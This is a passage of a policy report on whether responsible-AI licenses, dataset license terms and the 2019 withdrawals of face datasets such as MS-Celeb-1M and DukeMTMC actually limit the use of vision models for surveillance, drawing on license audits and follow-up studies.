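Mitchell also objects that distributors must require their users "to comply with" the restrictions. A lawyer would want users to agree to them, because agreement makes a contract. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat deters people even if nobody sues, so vague drafting weakens the deterrent. He sketches a stronger license that would oblige companies to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and would also let people harmed by misuse enforce them.

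The explanatory notes to BigCode's license state that users must accept it before getting access to the model, that they must agree not to use the model for the restricted purposes, and that the license is a contract as well as a copyright license. The drafters disagree with Mitchell about the duty to enforce. In *Responsible AI Licenses*, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) writes that enforcement "is not a duty" but an ability that open-source licenses do not provide. He regards the restrictions mainly as a way to establish norms among developers, who will in time know what they are expected to respect.

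The RAIL Initiative similarly advises licensors to write first to the person who broke the terms, then ask the website that hosts the model to take it down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. Takedown is a sensible remedy when someone has put a copy online without the restrictions, but it does not affect a copy on a police force's own computers.

### What popular perception models allow

The debate over Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) has mostly been about models that generate text or images. The general-purpose perception models that a surveillance developer would download are released under other licenses.

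CLIP computes an embedding for an image and for each of several descriptions, then picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. An operator could type "a man with a red backpack" and rank a day's footage by how closely it matches, without training anything. OpenAI's model card puts any deployment of the model out of scope, whether commercial or not, and makes no exception for surveillance. But the code repository has the MIT license, which lets people use the code however they like if they keep the copyright notice. LAION, a nonprofit that trained its own open version of CLIP, repeats OpenAI's warning in its model card on Hugging Face.

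In summer 2026, Hugging Face showed 6.4 million downloads in a month for a single version of CLIP. Automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same files inflate such counts, but it is hard to believe that all of those users are researchers who have deployed nothing.

Meta's recent vision models come with conditions that do bind the user. DINOv3 turns images into general-purpose features on which developers can build detectors and classifiers, and Segment Anything 3 (SAM 3) outlines objects in pictures and follows them through video. Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) and *SAM License* (2025) share a clause that forbids using the models for espionage, activities subject to ITAR (the US rules on exports of military technology), or "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare ...".

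The sentence could ban military uses in general or only those that trade law already prohibits. The grammar favors the narrower reading, since "including" directly follows the prohibited uses. The difference may not matter much for the drone unit, because a contractor that adapts a model to a military drone probably does work subject to ITAR. But it could determine whether an army may use a model to search its own archive of aerial photographs.

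Neither license mentions police, immigration authorities, shops or face recognition. Both require compliance with privacy law, so the city police force and the shop may use the models wherever the law lets them run a watchlist. Meta may change its terms with immediate effect, as long as the new ones are "similar in spirit". It could presumably tighten the privacy clause, but a new ban on policing might be hard to justify under that condition.

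YOLOv8, the detector in the City Sentinel prototype, has no use restrictions. Its developer, Ultralytics, offers it under the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL), which the RAIL Initiative lists among licenses without such restrictions. The AGPL does require anyone who distributes a modified version or runs it as an online service, whatever their purpose, to publish the source code. A surveillance vendor that wants to keep its code private can buy a commercial license from Ultralytics instead.

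Of these models, CLIP has the strictest language on surveillance, but that language is in a non-binding document. Face matching usually relies on specialized networks such as InsightFace's, whose developer restricts commercial use but not policing.

### How many models have use restrictions

In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face with a license. Of these, 41,700 (24 percent) had a responsible AI license (RAIL), up from 1 percent in September 2022 and 10 percent in January 2023. For their 2025 paper, they looked at 1,704,180 models. Almost 650,000 had a license, and 12.1 percent of those used RAIL-type licenses, while 61.5 percent used ordinary open-source licenses.

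The 2025 paper describes RAIL adoption as increasing, and the number of models with a RAIL did nearly double, to about 78,000 (12 percent of 650,000). But the number of licensed models grew almost fourfold, so the share with a RAIL halved. If few of the older models disappeared or changed their terms, only about 8 percent of the licensed models added between the two counts had a RAIL. The 2024 count listed Llama 2 separately from the RAILs. If the 2025 count did the same with Llama and similar licenses, the share of models with use restrictions is higher than 12 percent.

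These shares are also a poor measure of what developers prefer. In 2024, text-to-image models were the most common type with such a license, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw in a particular style has to keep the restrictions, so many of the 41,700 licenses probably reflect one decision by the makers of the original. RAILs ranked second by number of repositories but only fourth by downloads, so popular models were less likely to have one.

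The license generator offers better evidence of what licensors choose. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to produce 308 licenses, excluding obvious tests. More than half covered a model, and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type combined use restrictions with a research-only term. The form automatically adds the clauses on law enforcement, inferring personal information, and weaponry or warfare, so their presence in all 308 licenses is not evidence of demand.

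About 49 licenses, or 16 percent, included the optional clause on military surveillance. Even the most popular optional clause, which forbids deceiving others, appeared in only 25 percent. McDuff and colleagues think that people rarely picked the clauses on death and injury because such harms are hard to imagine from a text generator. Users may have skipped the military surveillance clause for a similar reason, and some may have thought that the mandatory ban on warfare already covered it. People who choose to use a RAIL generator are also more interested in restrictions than most developers. The group interviewed four experienced developers for the 2024 paper. All four had wanted to share their work openly but worried about its uses, and one said that licensing "was not our expertise".

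### Adding and dropping restrictions since 2025

Some developers have added license restrictions and others have removed them, but neither change has done much to limit surveillance. Meta released DINOv2 and SAM 2 under Apache 2.0, an open-source license with no limits on use, then switched to its own, more restrictive terms for DINOv3 in August 2025 and SAM 3 that November. The new restrictions follow the vocabulary of export law so closely that Meta seems more likely to have been motivated by legal exposure than by concern about cameras in public places.

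Some developers release their language models without use restrictions. DeepSeek, which had attached restrictions to V2 and V3, released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), from a Japanese project, gives several reasons for releasing its language models under Apache 2.0. Custom licenses take up users' time and add legal fees. People who intend to misuse a model may ignore the restrictions, while those who comply have to work out whether vague prohibitions cover their project, and some will give up on useful work. The paper adds that users are still responsible for avoiding harm when a license has no restrictions.

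Responsible AI licenses do burden careful users. In a Hugging Face thread titled *License*, the user Asaf-Yehudai asked for an MIT or Apache license on a model because lawyers had said that the existing one, a BigCode RAIL, could limit commercial use. A member of the Hugging Face team replied that the fine-tuned model had to inherit its base model's license.

The argument about misuse is less persuasive for surveillance than for fraud. A fraudster will ignore a license, but a city police force has lawyers and a procurement office, and it probably doesn't consider face matching misuse. Some forces will therefore take notice if a clause names law enforcement. The other half of the argument applies well to surveillance, since the shop and the drone unit show that a conscientious user could spend a long time on the wording without reaching an answer.

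Liu and colleagues applied the same policy to the models they used. They could have taken educational web pages for training from FineWeb-Edu, an existing collection whose makers had used Meta's Llama 3 to judge the pages. But they worried that Llama's terms might carry over, especially its naming rules and its special conditions for very large companies. So they had Qwen3, a Chinese model under Apache 2.0, grade the same 450,000 sample pages, trained a small classifier on the grades and ran it over 24.5 billion documents. The final pass took 128 processors about a day and a half.

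## Whether restrictions survive from dataset to model to product

Liu and colleagues made an effort to keep Llama's license terms from carrying over to their training data, which few developers do. Researchers tracing licenses through public repositories since 2021 have found that most non-commercial terms and use restrictions disappear after one or two steps of reuse.

A use restriction can still bind people after its notice, such as a license file or an entry on a download page, has been lost. A copyright license is permission from the rights holder, and someone who leaves it off a copy can't pass on wider permission than they have, so the next user may infringe without knowing it. Terms that rest only on an agreement are weaker, because a colleague who receives the files hasn't agreed to them. The position is even less clear for model weights, since no precedent settles whether copyright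 protects them, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes.

A licensor who wants to sue must show that the vendor had a legal duty to follow the restriction. But most compliance is voluntary and depends on the license listed with the model. If a vendor's engineers find an MIT license on a face recognition model, the vendor will probably ship it in good faith, even if the model was trained on research-only data.

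### Four ways to lose a condition

The simplest way to lose a dataset's restrictions is to publish a cleaned copy without a license file. Microsoft's license for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited anyone from distributing the dataset or its derivatives, but other researchers published cleaned versions anyway. Someone who downloads a copy without the license would have to look for the terms on the original dataset's page, which Microsoft took down in 2019. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan could find the license only in a web archive (*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, 2021).

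Weights can also get a new license. For example, a developer might put the MIT license on a repository that contains both training code and weights trained on the restricted faces. The developer may have meant the license only for the code, but it seems to cover everything in the repository.

Fine-tuning adds another publisher, who may pass on a restriction without saying where it came from. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines a Central Kurdish speech release built on F5-TTS, whose code has the MIT license but whose weights allow only non-commercial use. A single license bars commercial use and adaptations of the whole release. The documentation doesn't mention that the ban on commercial use came with the F5-TTS weights and the ban on adaptations came with permission to use audiobook recordings. A company that wanted to pay for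 commercial rights would naturally ask the Kurdish team, which can't grant them.

Finally, code can download weights automatically. InsightFace's Python package has the MIT license, while the networks it downloads are for non-commercial research only. InsightFace states that this restriction covers both automatic and manual downloads, but a developer can install the package and match faces without opening the page that contains this statement.

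Two collections on Hugging Face show that whether license terms stay with a model can depend on who copies it. UniFace, a set of face models from many sources, lists the license of each file and warns that six InsightFace networks must not be used in commercial products. *Insightface Models* is a backup that someone uploaded because the automatic download had stopped working. Its description explains the download problem but gives no license terms.

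### From face photographs to face networks

Peng and colleagues made the first count of restrictions lost between dataset and model, in a study of nearly 1,000 papers that cite three face and person datasets. They identified six types of network that developers commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M. For each type, they checked the repositories linked from the papers, any third-party versions mentioned there and the first ten results of a GitHub search, and found 21 repositories with trained models.

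Only three of the 21 kept the non-commercial designation. Nine had licenses that permit commercial use (seven MIT, one Apache 2.0 and one BSD), and nine had no license. Peng and colleagues elsewhere count the other 18 as released under commercial licenses, but this is true of only half of them. Developers may still read a missing license as permission.

InsightFace appears on both sides of this count because its training code folder carried the research-only term, while its list of downloadable models had no license. InsightFace's *Enterprise Face & Person AI* page now states the term for the trained models as well. Buying a commercial license removes InsightFace's own condition, but not any condition that still applies to the training photographs.

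Terms survived better from one dataset to the next. All four available derivatives of DukeMTMC kept the non-commercial designation, as did four of the seven derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M. The licenses may explain the difference. Duke's was a Creative Commons license that required people to release adaptations under the same terms, and copies of it remained in the derivatives' repositories. Microsoft's prohibited distribution, so it set no terms for people who distributed the data anyway. This is only a guess from eleven datasets, but it suggests that a licensor who expects copies should write terms for them.

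Developers have trained many general image networks on ImageNet, and these show the same pattern as the face models. ImageNet's terms allow only "non-commercial research and educational purposes". Peng and colleagues searched GitHub for networks trained on it and found twelve repositories, three of which restricted commercial use.

These samples are small and consist of whatever a search returned, so they can't be used to estimate a percentage for the whole field. But a developer running the same search would have found the same repositories, so they are fairly good evidence of what a face recognition start-up would have seen in 2021.

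### What the maintainers said

Most developers never visit such repositories, because their software already includes the networks. Keras, PyTorch and MXNet, three frameworks for building neural networks, all included models trained on ImageNet. To find out how people understood the legal position, Peng and colleagues collected 14 online discussions about using such models commercially. One participant wrote that more or less everyone assumes data licenses don't apply to trained models, because "it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Another pointed out that it is hard to prove what a commercial model was trained on.

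A Keras representative said that trained weights generally have their own license, which "isn't inherited from the license of the dataset". A PyTorch representative reported guidance from the legal team that the weights "may be considered derivative enough to be ok for commercial use". In copyright law, a derivative work usually needs permission, so the representative seems to have meant that the weights are far enough removed from the pictures. Both representatives declined to give an official answer.

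PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* now warns that the networks may have terms "derived from the dataset used for training" and that users must determine for themselves whether they may use them. Users who check can find two different licenses. For example, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) lists its ResNet-18 weights under both a BSD license, from PyTorch's image library, and a non-commercial license, from ImageNet.

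Research-only terms on datasets limit what some companies release, even though no court has told them they must comply. NVIDIA released NV-Embed, a text embedding model, under a non-commercial license. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) quotes a company representative who explained that NVIDIA had trained it on non-commercial datasets, "so we could not declare it's commercial model". NVIDIA has lawyers and is an obvious target for a lawsuit, which may explain its caution.

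A company fairly clearly breaches ImageNet's terms if it trains its own network on the dataset for a product, but a loophole lets it get the same benefit by downloading an already trained network without ever accepting those terms.

### The 2025 audit

Jewitt, Li and colleagues measured license drift on a much larger scale in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). In April 2025 they collected the license tags of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub for Python files containing the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. Because a name can appear in a comment, they parsed each file to check that the code loaded the model. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They used a scanner to read the license files in each project.

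The study sorted the licenses into categories and measured the retention rate, which is the share of links on which the downstream item has the same category as the upstream one. The categories include permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, share-alike licenses, which require adaptations to carry the same or compatible terms, and machine-learning licenses, such as RAILs and the Llama licenses.

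Only 20.7 percent of models trained on non-commercial datasets kept a non-commercial license. From model to GitHub project, 6.7 percent of non-commercial licenses were kept, as were only 0.4 percent of machine-learning licenses. Permissive licenses were kept far more often, at 82.8 percent from dataset to model and 91.9 percent from model to project.

The group found that 35.5 percent of links from a model to a project (128,568 of 362,424) conflict with the model's license. Nearly 85 percent of these conflicts involve a model under a machine-learning license used in a project under a permissive one. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the rule that a project using such a model must include the model's terms. When the group applied two older compatibility tables to the same links, the conflict rate fell to 3.2 percent with one and 1.1 percent with the other. Those tables, written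 by software lawyers, have no entries for bans on particular uses, so the lower rates probably miss real conflicts.

The 99.6 percent figure probably includes many projects that don't violate any license. The audit identifies projects by the line of code that loads a model by name. Running that code downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where the original license still applies. The project's own license covers the project's code. BigScience's license requires people who distribute the model or a derivative to pass on its restrictions, and a developer who publishes only a line of code arguably distributes neither. It is a problem that only 0.4 percent of projects display the restrictions, but that doesn't show that the rest breached them.

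More of the license conflicts come from carelessness than from real incompatibility. The group's tool, which looks for a license compatible with everything a project uses, found one for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and projects. But choosing a different license can't resolve the conflict when a commercial product uses a model trained on data licensed only for non-commercial use. The developer would have to choose another model.

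### Multiplying the steps

The two retention rates invite a calculation. Suppose 1,000 links lead from non-commercial datasets to models. About 207 of the models keep a non-commercial label. If projects preserve those labels at the average rate of 6.7 percent, about 14 of the original 1,000 still have one at the end:

0.207 × 0.067 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percent.

Jewitt and colleagues didn't publish an end-to-end retention rate for non-commercial labels, and their conflict rates suggest that multiplying the rates for each step wouldn't give a reliable estimate. When they compared datasets directly with projects, 25.0 percent of 204,307 links conflicted. That is lower than the 35.5 percent for the step from model to project, because the direct comparison leaves out use restrictions added by model developers.

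*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a better check. It followed 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. For the 87,639 chains with a recognizable license at every stage, it measured directly whether the dataset's license category reappeared on the application. The table compares the product of the 2025 rates with the rates measured in 2026.

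| License category | Dataset to model, 2025 | Model to project, 2025 | Product of the two | Measured end to end, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% | 76% | 95.1% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% | 1.4% | Below 7% |
| Share-alike | 3.9% | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.7% |

Multiplication gives too low a figure for permissive and share-alike licenses, by a factor of about 70 for share-alike. Part of the gap may come from the two audits' different samples. The 2026 audit also groups non-commercial licenses with licenses that forbid adaptations. But there are good reasons to expect a gap.

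A lost label can reappear by chance. A developer who knows nothing about the dataset may choose a share-alike license for the application, and the audit then counts the category as retained. The steps also aren't independent, since a team careful enough to keep a term on its model may attract careful users. The second rate also covers every non-commercial model, including those whose developers chose the term themselves so they could sell commercial licenses. Those models may lose their labels more or less often than models that inherited the term from a dataset.

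The 1.4 percent is best treated as a rough illustration. The 2026 audit gives a firmer upper limit, with fewer than 7 percent of restrictive Creative Commons labels reaching the application. The license of the wukong100m dataset forbids commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models that descend from it kept such a license.

### Missing labels and silent ones

Of the 232,270 chains in the 2026 audit, 62.3 percent pass through at least one dataset, model or application with no declared license. A few old, popular datasets cause most of these gaps. The most relevant for perception models is ImageNet-1K, a standard part of ImageNet, which is used by 243 models and, through them, 1,709 applications. Of those models, 208 have a definite license. For example, Meta's ConvNeXt, an image network trained on ImageNet-1K, is under Apache 2.0.

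Jewitt and colleagues class ImageNet-1K as having no declared license, but the terms quoted by Peng and colleagues limit ImageNet to non-commercial research. The audit relies on Hugging Face tags, so it misses terms posted on other websites. It therefore doesn't count those 243 models as having lost a non-commercial term, although most of them have. As a result, it may underestimate how often vision models lose license restrictions.

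Models with missing license labels could follow their parent models' terms at a very different rate from labeled ones. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tested this for language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. More than half of the license fields were empty, so they trained classifiers to predict the missing licenses from technical files that come with each model. Adding the predicted licenses raised the share of incompatible license patterns only from 34.8 to 36.8 percent. Predicted licenses are a poor substitute for real ones, but these results don't suggest that unlabeled models follow their parents' terms any better.

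Machine-learning licenses were preserved more often in the 2026 audit than in the same group's 2025 audit. They carried over from datasets to models in 55.8 percent of cases and from models to applications in 4.2 percent. The second figure is still very low, but it is ten times the 0.4 percent in the earlier audit, which shows how much the results depend on the sample. Of the 321 applications with a known license that used BigCode's StarCoder, 314 dropped its use restrictions.

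When these licenses are dropped, the restriction lost is more often a clause on law enforcement than a ban on surveillance. Jewitt and colleagues describe the licenses as banning uses such as surveillance, but many of them are Open RAIL-M, which doesn't mention surveillance.

### Neglect or evasion

Developers might drop restrictions to avoid complying with them, or through neglect. An audit of permissive licenses helps to separate these explanations, since developers gain little by evading a duty to keep a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 28,724 chains whose dataset, model and application were all labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD. These licenses require anyone who redistributes the files to include the license text.

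In the preprint, 96.5 percent of the datasets and 95.8 percent of the models lacked that text. For the few that had both the text and a proper copyright notice, the notice appeared in 16 of 58 models trained on such datasets (28 percent) and in 121 of the 2,104 cases where an application used such a model (6 percent). The lab behind the preprint, SAILResearch (2026), has since rebuilt the data with a stricter test of model use and corrected the numbers for the final version, so the percentages may have changed.

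The 6 percent is close to the 6.7 percent for non-commercial labels at the same step. One audit measured a line of text and the other a license category, but the similarity suggests that many developers drop whatever comes with a model, harmless or not. That fits how GitHub and Hugging Face work. GitHub projects conventionally have a license file in their main folder, and about 92 percent of the applications included the full text. On Hugging Face, the license is usually an entry in the model card, which a program doesn't download if it fetches only the weights.

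Some developers probably also evade restrictions deliberately. In the 2026 audit, when a restrictive label disappeared, the replacement was nearly always permissive. Jewitt and colleagues think that developers who face a condition they can't satisfy either choose a familiar permissive license or declare nothing. Software companies have long used scanners that warn them about copyleft code in a product, but no comparable tool tracks a restriction from a dataset on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub.

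Fine-tuning changes licenses less often, at least on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and compared the licenses of 320,065 fine-tuned models with those of the models they came from. The license had changed in only 15 percent of pairs. That figure doesn't show how often restrictions survive, because Apache 2.0 and MIT make up more than 60 percent of the reported licenses, and developers have little reason to replace them. When licenses did change, they mostly moved from restrictive ones, such as Google's Gemma terms, toward permissive or copyleft ones. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal action.

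They also found that a fine-tuned model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derivative models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. This matters for CLIP because its model card warns against surveillance, but nobody who fine-tunes it has to repeat that warning.

### Public repositories and private vendors

None of the large audits looked for surveillance. They count public projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, many of them student exercises, demonstrations or language tools, while vendors that sell face recognition to police forces keep their code private. The audits can also trace a license from a dataset only when developers disclose their training data, and only 7.1 percent of models on Hugging Face name it. Jewitt and colleagues say they can't tell whether developers who disclose follow licenses better or worse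 than the rest. Only the count by Peng and colleagues concerns face recognition, and it covers 21 repositories.

Commercial vendors might follow licenses more carefully than the average GitHub user, as NVIDIA did, or less carefully, since outsiders can't read their code. The audits don't show which is true.

A use restriction only has to stay attached as far as the weights for a vendor to see it, because the vendor turns the weights into a product itself. A vendor that takes face networks directly from InsightFace can find the research-only term on the project's page, even if the term was lost at an earlier step. If the vendor instead takes one of the MIT-labeled versions that Peng and colleagues found, the term had already disappeared between the photographs and the weights.

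A vendor that downloads a model can see a RAIL's clause on law enforcement, but the clause reaches the police force only if the vendor also passes it on through its product and sales contract. The public figures for that kind of handover are the 0.4 percent from 2025 and the 4.2 percent from 2026. A vendor also has a stronger motive than a GitHub user to leave the clause out, because it would forbid the customer from using the product it had just bought.

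## What happened when face datasets were withdrawn

Creators who doubt that people will follow a dataset's license can withdraw, or retract, the dataset by no longer distributing it. Hospitals and police forces both lose the download, whatever they intended to do with the data. Peng and colleagues describe two ways withdrawal can reduce harm. It can prevent people who don't already have the files from getting them. It can also signal that using the data is wrong, which may persuade people with copies to stop and gives conferences a reason to refuse papers based on the data.

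Three well-known datasets disappeared from their creators' websites in spring 2019, long enough ago to judge both effects.

### Three datasets disappear

Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace had searched research papers to find out who used dozens of face and person datasets, and the Financial Times drew on their work for a report in April 2019. One of the datasets was DukeMTMC, which a team at Duke University filmed on one day in March 2014. Eight cameras each recorded about 85 minutes of students walking to and from class. The team released more than 2 million frames of roughly 2,000 people so that researchers could compare methods for tracking several people across cameras.

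*A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019) reports that Chinese researchers accounted for 143 of the citations that Harvey and LaPlace verified, nearly half of the total, and American researchers for 57. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists papers from Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime, CloudWalk, IBM, Microsoft, two Chinese military academies and the US Department of Homeland Security. The license barred commercial use, but these organizations were publishing research, which Harvey says fitted the dataset's original purpose perfectly.

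Duke took the dataset's website down on April 25, 2019, after press reports led its institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, to investigate. A university vice president told The Duke Chronicle that the board had approved recording in a "defined indoor space", with the data available only on request. The researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. In a letter to the newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), Carlo Tomasi, one of the dataset's creators, admitted both deviations and apologized to the people he had recorded. He wrote that posters at the entrances had told passers-by how to have their data erased, and that nobody had asked. He did not use the letter to ask researchers who had copies to stop using them.

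Microsoft gave less of an explanation for withdrawing MS-Celeb-1M. The "celebrities" in the dataset included many people who merely had a public profile. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, found 798 journalists through a keyword search. The dataset also included Shoshana Zuboff, a critic of technology companies' surveillance, and Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft took the website down so quietly that later accounts date the removal anywhere from April to June 2019. The company told the Financial Times that a former employee had run the site for academic purposes and that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over" (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*). Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about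 European data protection law. Microsoft said it was not aware of any implications under that law.

Brainwash contained 11,917 pictures from a webcam in a San Francisco café of the same name, with 81,973 heads marked for training head detectors. In *Brainwash Dataset*, Harvey found it in two papers from China's National University of Defense Technology. He lists its original license as a public domain dedication, which forbade no use, so removal was the only control left. According to the Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions*, the dataset was removed a month after the Financial Times mentioned it. The only explanation in the repository record, *Brainwash dataset* (Stewart, 2015), is that the removal was "at the request of the depositor".

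Peng and colleagues also count VGGFace2, an Oxford collection of 3.3 million pictures of 9,131 people, among the datasets that their creators retracted after Harvey's investigation. Anyone can still find it as a torrent, listed as *Vggface2*, which users download from one another's computers.

The three explanations from 2019 have different implications for people who already had the files. If Duke's researchers broke the conditions under which they could film, every copy of their dataset has that defect, but the end of a contest doesn't make anything wrong with the copies. Peng and colleagues found that neither Microsoft nor the Duke team clearly told people to stop using the data, and Stanford's record for Brainwash contains no clear instruction to stop either. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, while the Duke dataset's web address returned an error and Microsoft's page contained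 only filler text.

### What people could still download

Peng and colleagues checked what remained of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC about two years after the datasets were withdrawn in 2019. They also read a 20 percent sample of the papers citing the datasets or their derivatives, and counted uses in papers published in 2020.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | No copy found |
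| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories with trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020, in the 20 percent sample | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in one year, derivatives included. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list. The counts don't measure how often the datasets would have been used without the withdrawals. Research on person re-identification was growing quickly at the time, so a dataset that many people had abandoned could still have kept a steady number of users.

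A later search of GitHub found far less. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) searched for the names of withdrawn datasets and found only material for cleaning the data, and no machine learning system that had used it. But a project that trains on MS1MV3, or downloads a network trained on it, may never mention "MS-Celeb-1M". Peng and colleagues had a better way to find such projects because they started from the kinds of network that developers commonly train on the data.

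MS-Celeb-1M remained almost as easy to get after Microsoft withdrew it. In June 2019, shortly after Harvey wrote about its disappearance, the dataset appeared on Academic Torrents, and by June 10 people had downloaded it 44 times. Hyper.ai, a Chinese company, supplied most of the copies. Harvey told the Financial Times that the dataset was now separate from "any licensing, rules or controls that Microsoft previously had over it". The withdrawal slightly worsened this lack of control, since Microsoft's terms went offline with the files.

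By contrast, Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original DukeMTMC video anywhere, so someone who wants hours of synchronized footage of those students now has to get it privately from a person who kept it. This withdrawal reduced supply, probably more clearly than any of the others, but it came too late for the companies and military academies that had already published results. Duke could not write to them because it had put the data on an open website and, as its vice president said, had "no way of knowing" how people had used it. If the researchers had released the data only on request, as the review board had approved, the university would have had a list of people to contact.

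### Why DukeMTMC-ReID outlived DukeMTMC

DukeMTMC-ReID is a set of cropped images for testing person re-identification. Its makers cut 36,411 images from the video using the boxes that the Duke team had drawn around pedestrians: 16,522 for training, 2,228 to use as search queries and 17,661 to search through. As far as Peng and colleagues could tell, the process could be fully automated, which made it far cheaper than filming and labeling people from scratch.

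The pictures cropped from Duke's video became more popular than the video itself. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy counted 135 papers that used Duke data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets, so most researchers didn't need Duke's website. Other people hosted the cropped pictures, and Duke's license let anyone share adaptations under the same terms. Those hosts had no obvious reason to stop when the original went offline.

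Researchers also kept using the derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, because it let them compare their methods with earlier ones. A paper on re-identification normally reports its scores on a few standard datasets next to those of earlier methods. Researchers who leave out DukeMTMC-ReID lose part of that comparison, and reviewers may ask why they omitted it. Each new paper that includes it adds another score for later papers to compare with.

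The derivatives of MS-Celeb-1M were better than the original, about half of which was noise. In October 2019, months after Microsoft had taken the dataset's site down, a workshop at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference, held a face recognition contest based on a cleaned version. Imperial College London and InsightFace organized the contest and offered the faces as a 25-gigabyte download, with prize money from Huawei and DeepGlint, according to Harvey. The following month, even Microsoft's own researchers posted a paper on recognizing facial movements for which they had used MS-Celeb-1M in training, and they published a smaller version of the dataset on GitHub.

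Some derivatives are quite far from the original purpose. QMUL-SurvFace, a test set for recognizing faces in poor-quality surveillance images, includes students from the Duke footage. Harvey reports that the dataset was partly funded by SeeQuestor, which supplies software to law enforcement agencies, including Scotland Yard and the Queensland Police. This is a closer link to policing than is documented for most datasets, but it doesn't show that any police product was trained on images of the Duke students.

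A dataset's list of names can also stay in use after its images are withdrawn. Microsoft had published a list of a million people, 900,000 of whom had no photographs yet, so that others could collect images of them. Researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list to gather about 7 million more images of 285,000 people. WebFace260M also used names from Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M. Its makers searched for them on Google Images, according to *Towards Large-scale Masked Face Recognition* (2023), so they didn't need any files from Microsoft's image collection.

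### What a trained network keeps

Deleting photographs doesn't change a network already trained on them. In *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, Dulhanty and Wong (2020) tested whether a face recognition network is better at identifying people whose pictures were in its training set.

They took a network that a group at Imperial College London had trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M containing 93,431 people, and tested it on pictures from VGGFace2. By comparing names, they found 5,902 people in VGGFace2 who were in the training set and 3,229 who were not. From each group they drew 500 men and 500 women at random, with 50 pictures each. They then hid one picture of a person among about a million MegaFace photographs of other people and searched with each of that person's other 49 pictures. Repeating this for every picture made 2.45 million searches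 per group (1,000 × 50 × 49). The table gives the share of searches in which the hidden picture ranked first.

| | In the training set | Not in the training set | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.71% | 75.73% | 3.98 |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% | 6.76 |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% | 1.20 |

The network found people in its training set somewhat more easily than other people, and women accounted for nearly all of the difference. Dulhanty and Wong suspect that the training set contains too few women for the network to generalize well to new ones. This problem didn't affect women who were in the training set.

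The experiment covers only one network and one training set. The people who appear in both celebrity collections may be more famous than the rest and have better pictures online. Both collections came from web searches, so the network may have trained on some of the test pictures, which would exaggerate the effect. Errors in matching names would understate it by putting people from the training set into the wrong group. The million pictures also always included the right person, whereas most people who pass a police camera are not on the watchlist. The advantage may be larger at the strict thresholds that a watchlist needs, since Dai and colleagues warn that overlap between training and test data can inflate results by as much as an order of magnitude when false matches have to be rare.

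Dulhanty and Wong consider the four-point difference a serious privacy problem because nobody in these datasets had consented. The 75.73 percent matters more for judging withdrawal, because it means the network picked people it had never seen out of a million faces three times out of four. Anyone who had their pictures removed from MS-Celeb-1M before training would have gained little protection, because the network would still have learned from the other 93,000 people how to tell faces apart. The dataset's main product is therefore a general ability, stored in weights that Microsoft's takedown didn't affect. Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with such weights, and 20 were still online.

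### The datasets in recent papers

Nobody seems to have updated the count by Peng and colleagues to cover the past few years. Papers that use the withdrawn data are easy to find, but searching by dataset name misses everyone who stopped using it, so these examples can't show how common its use is.

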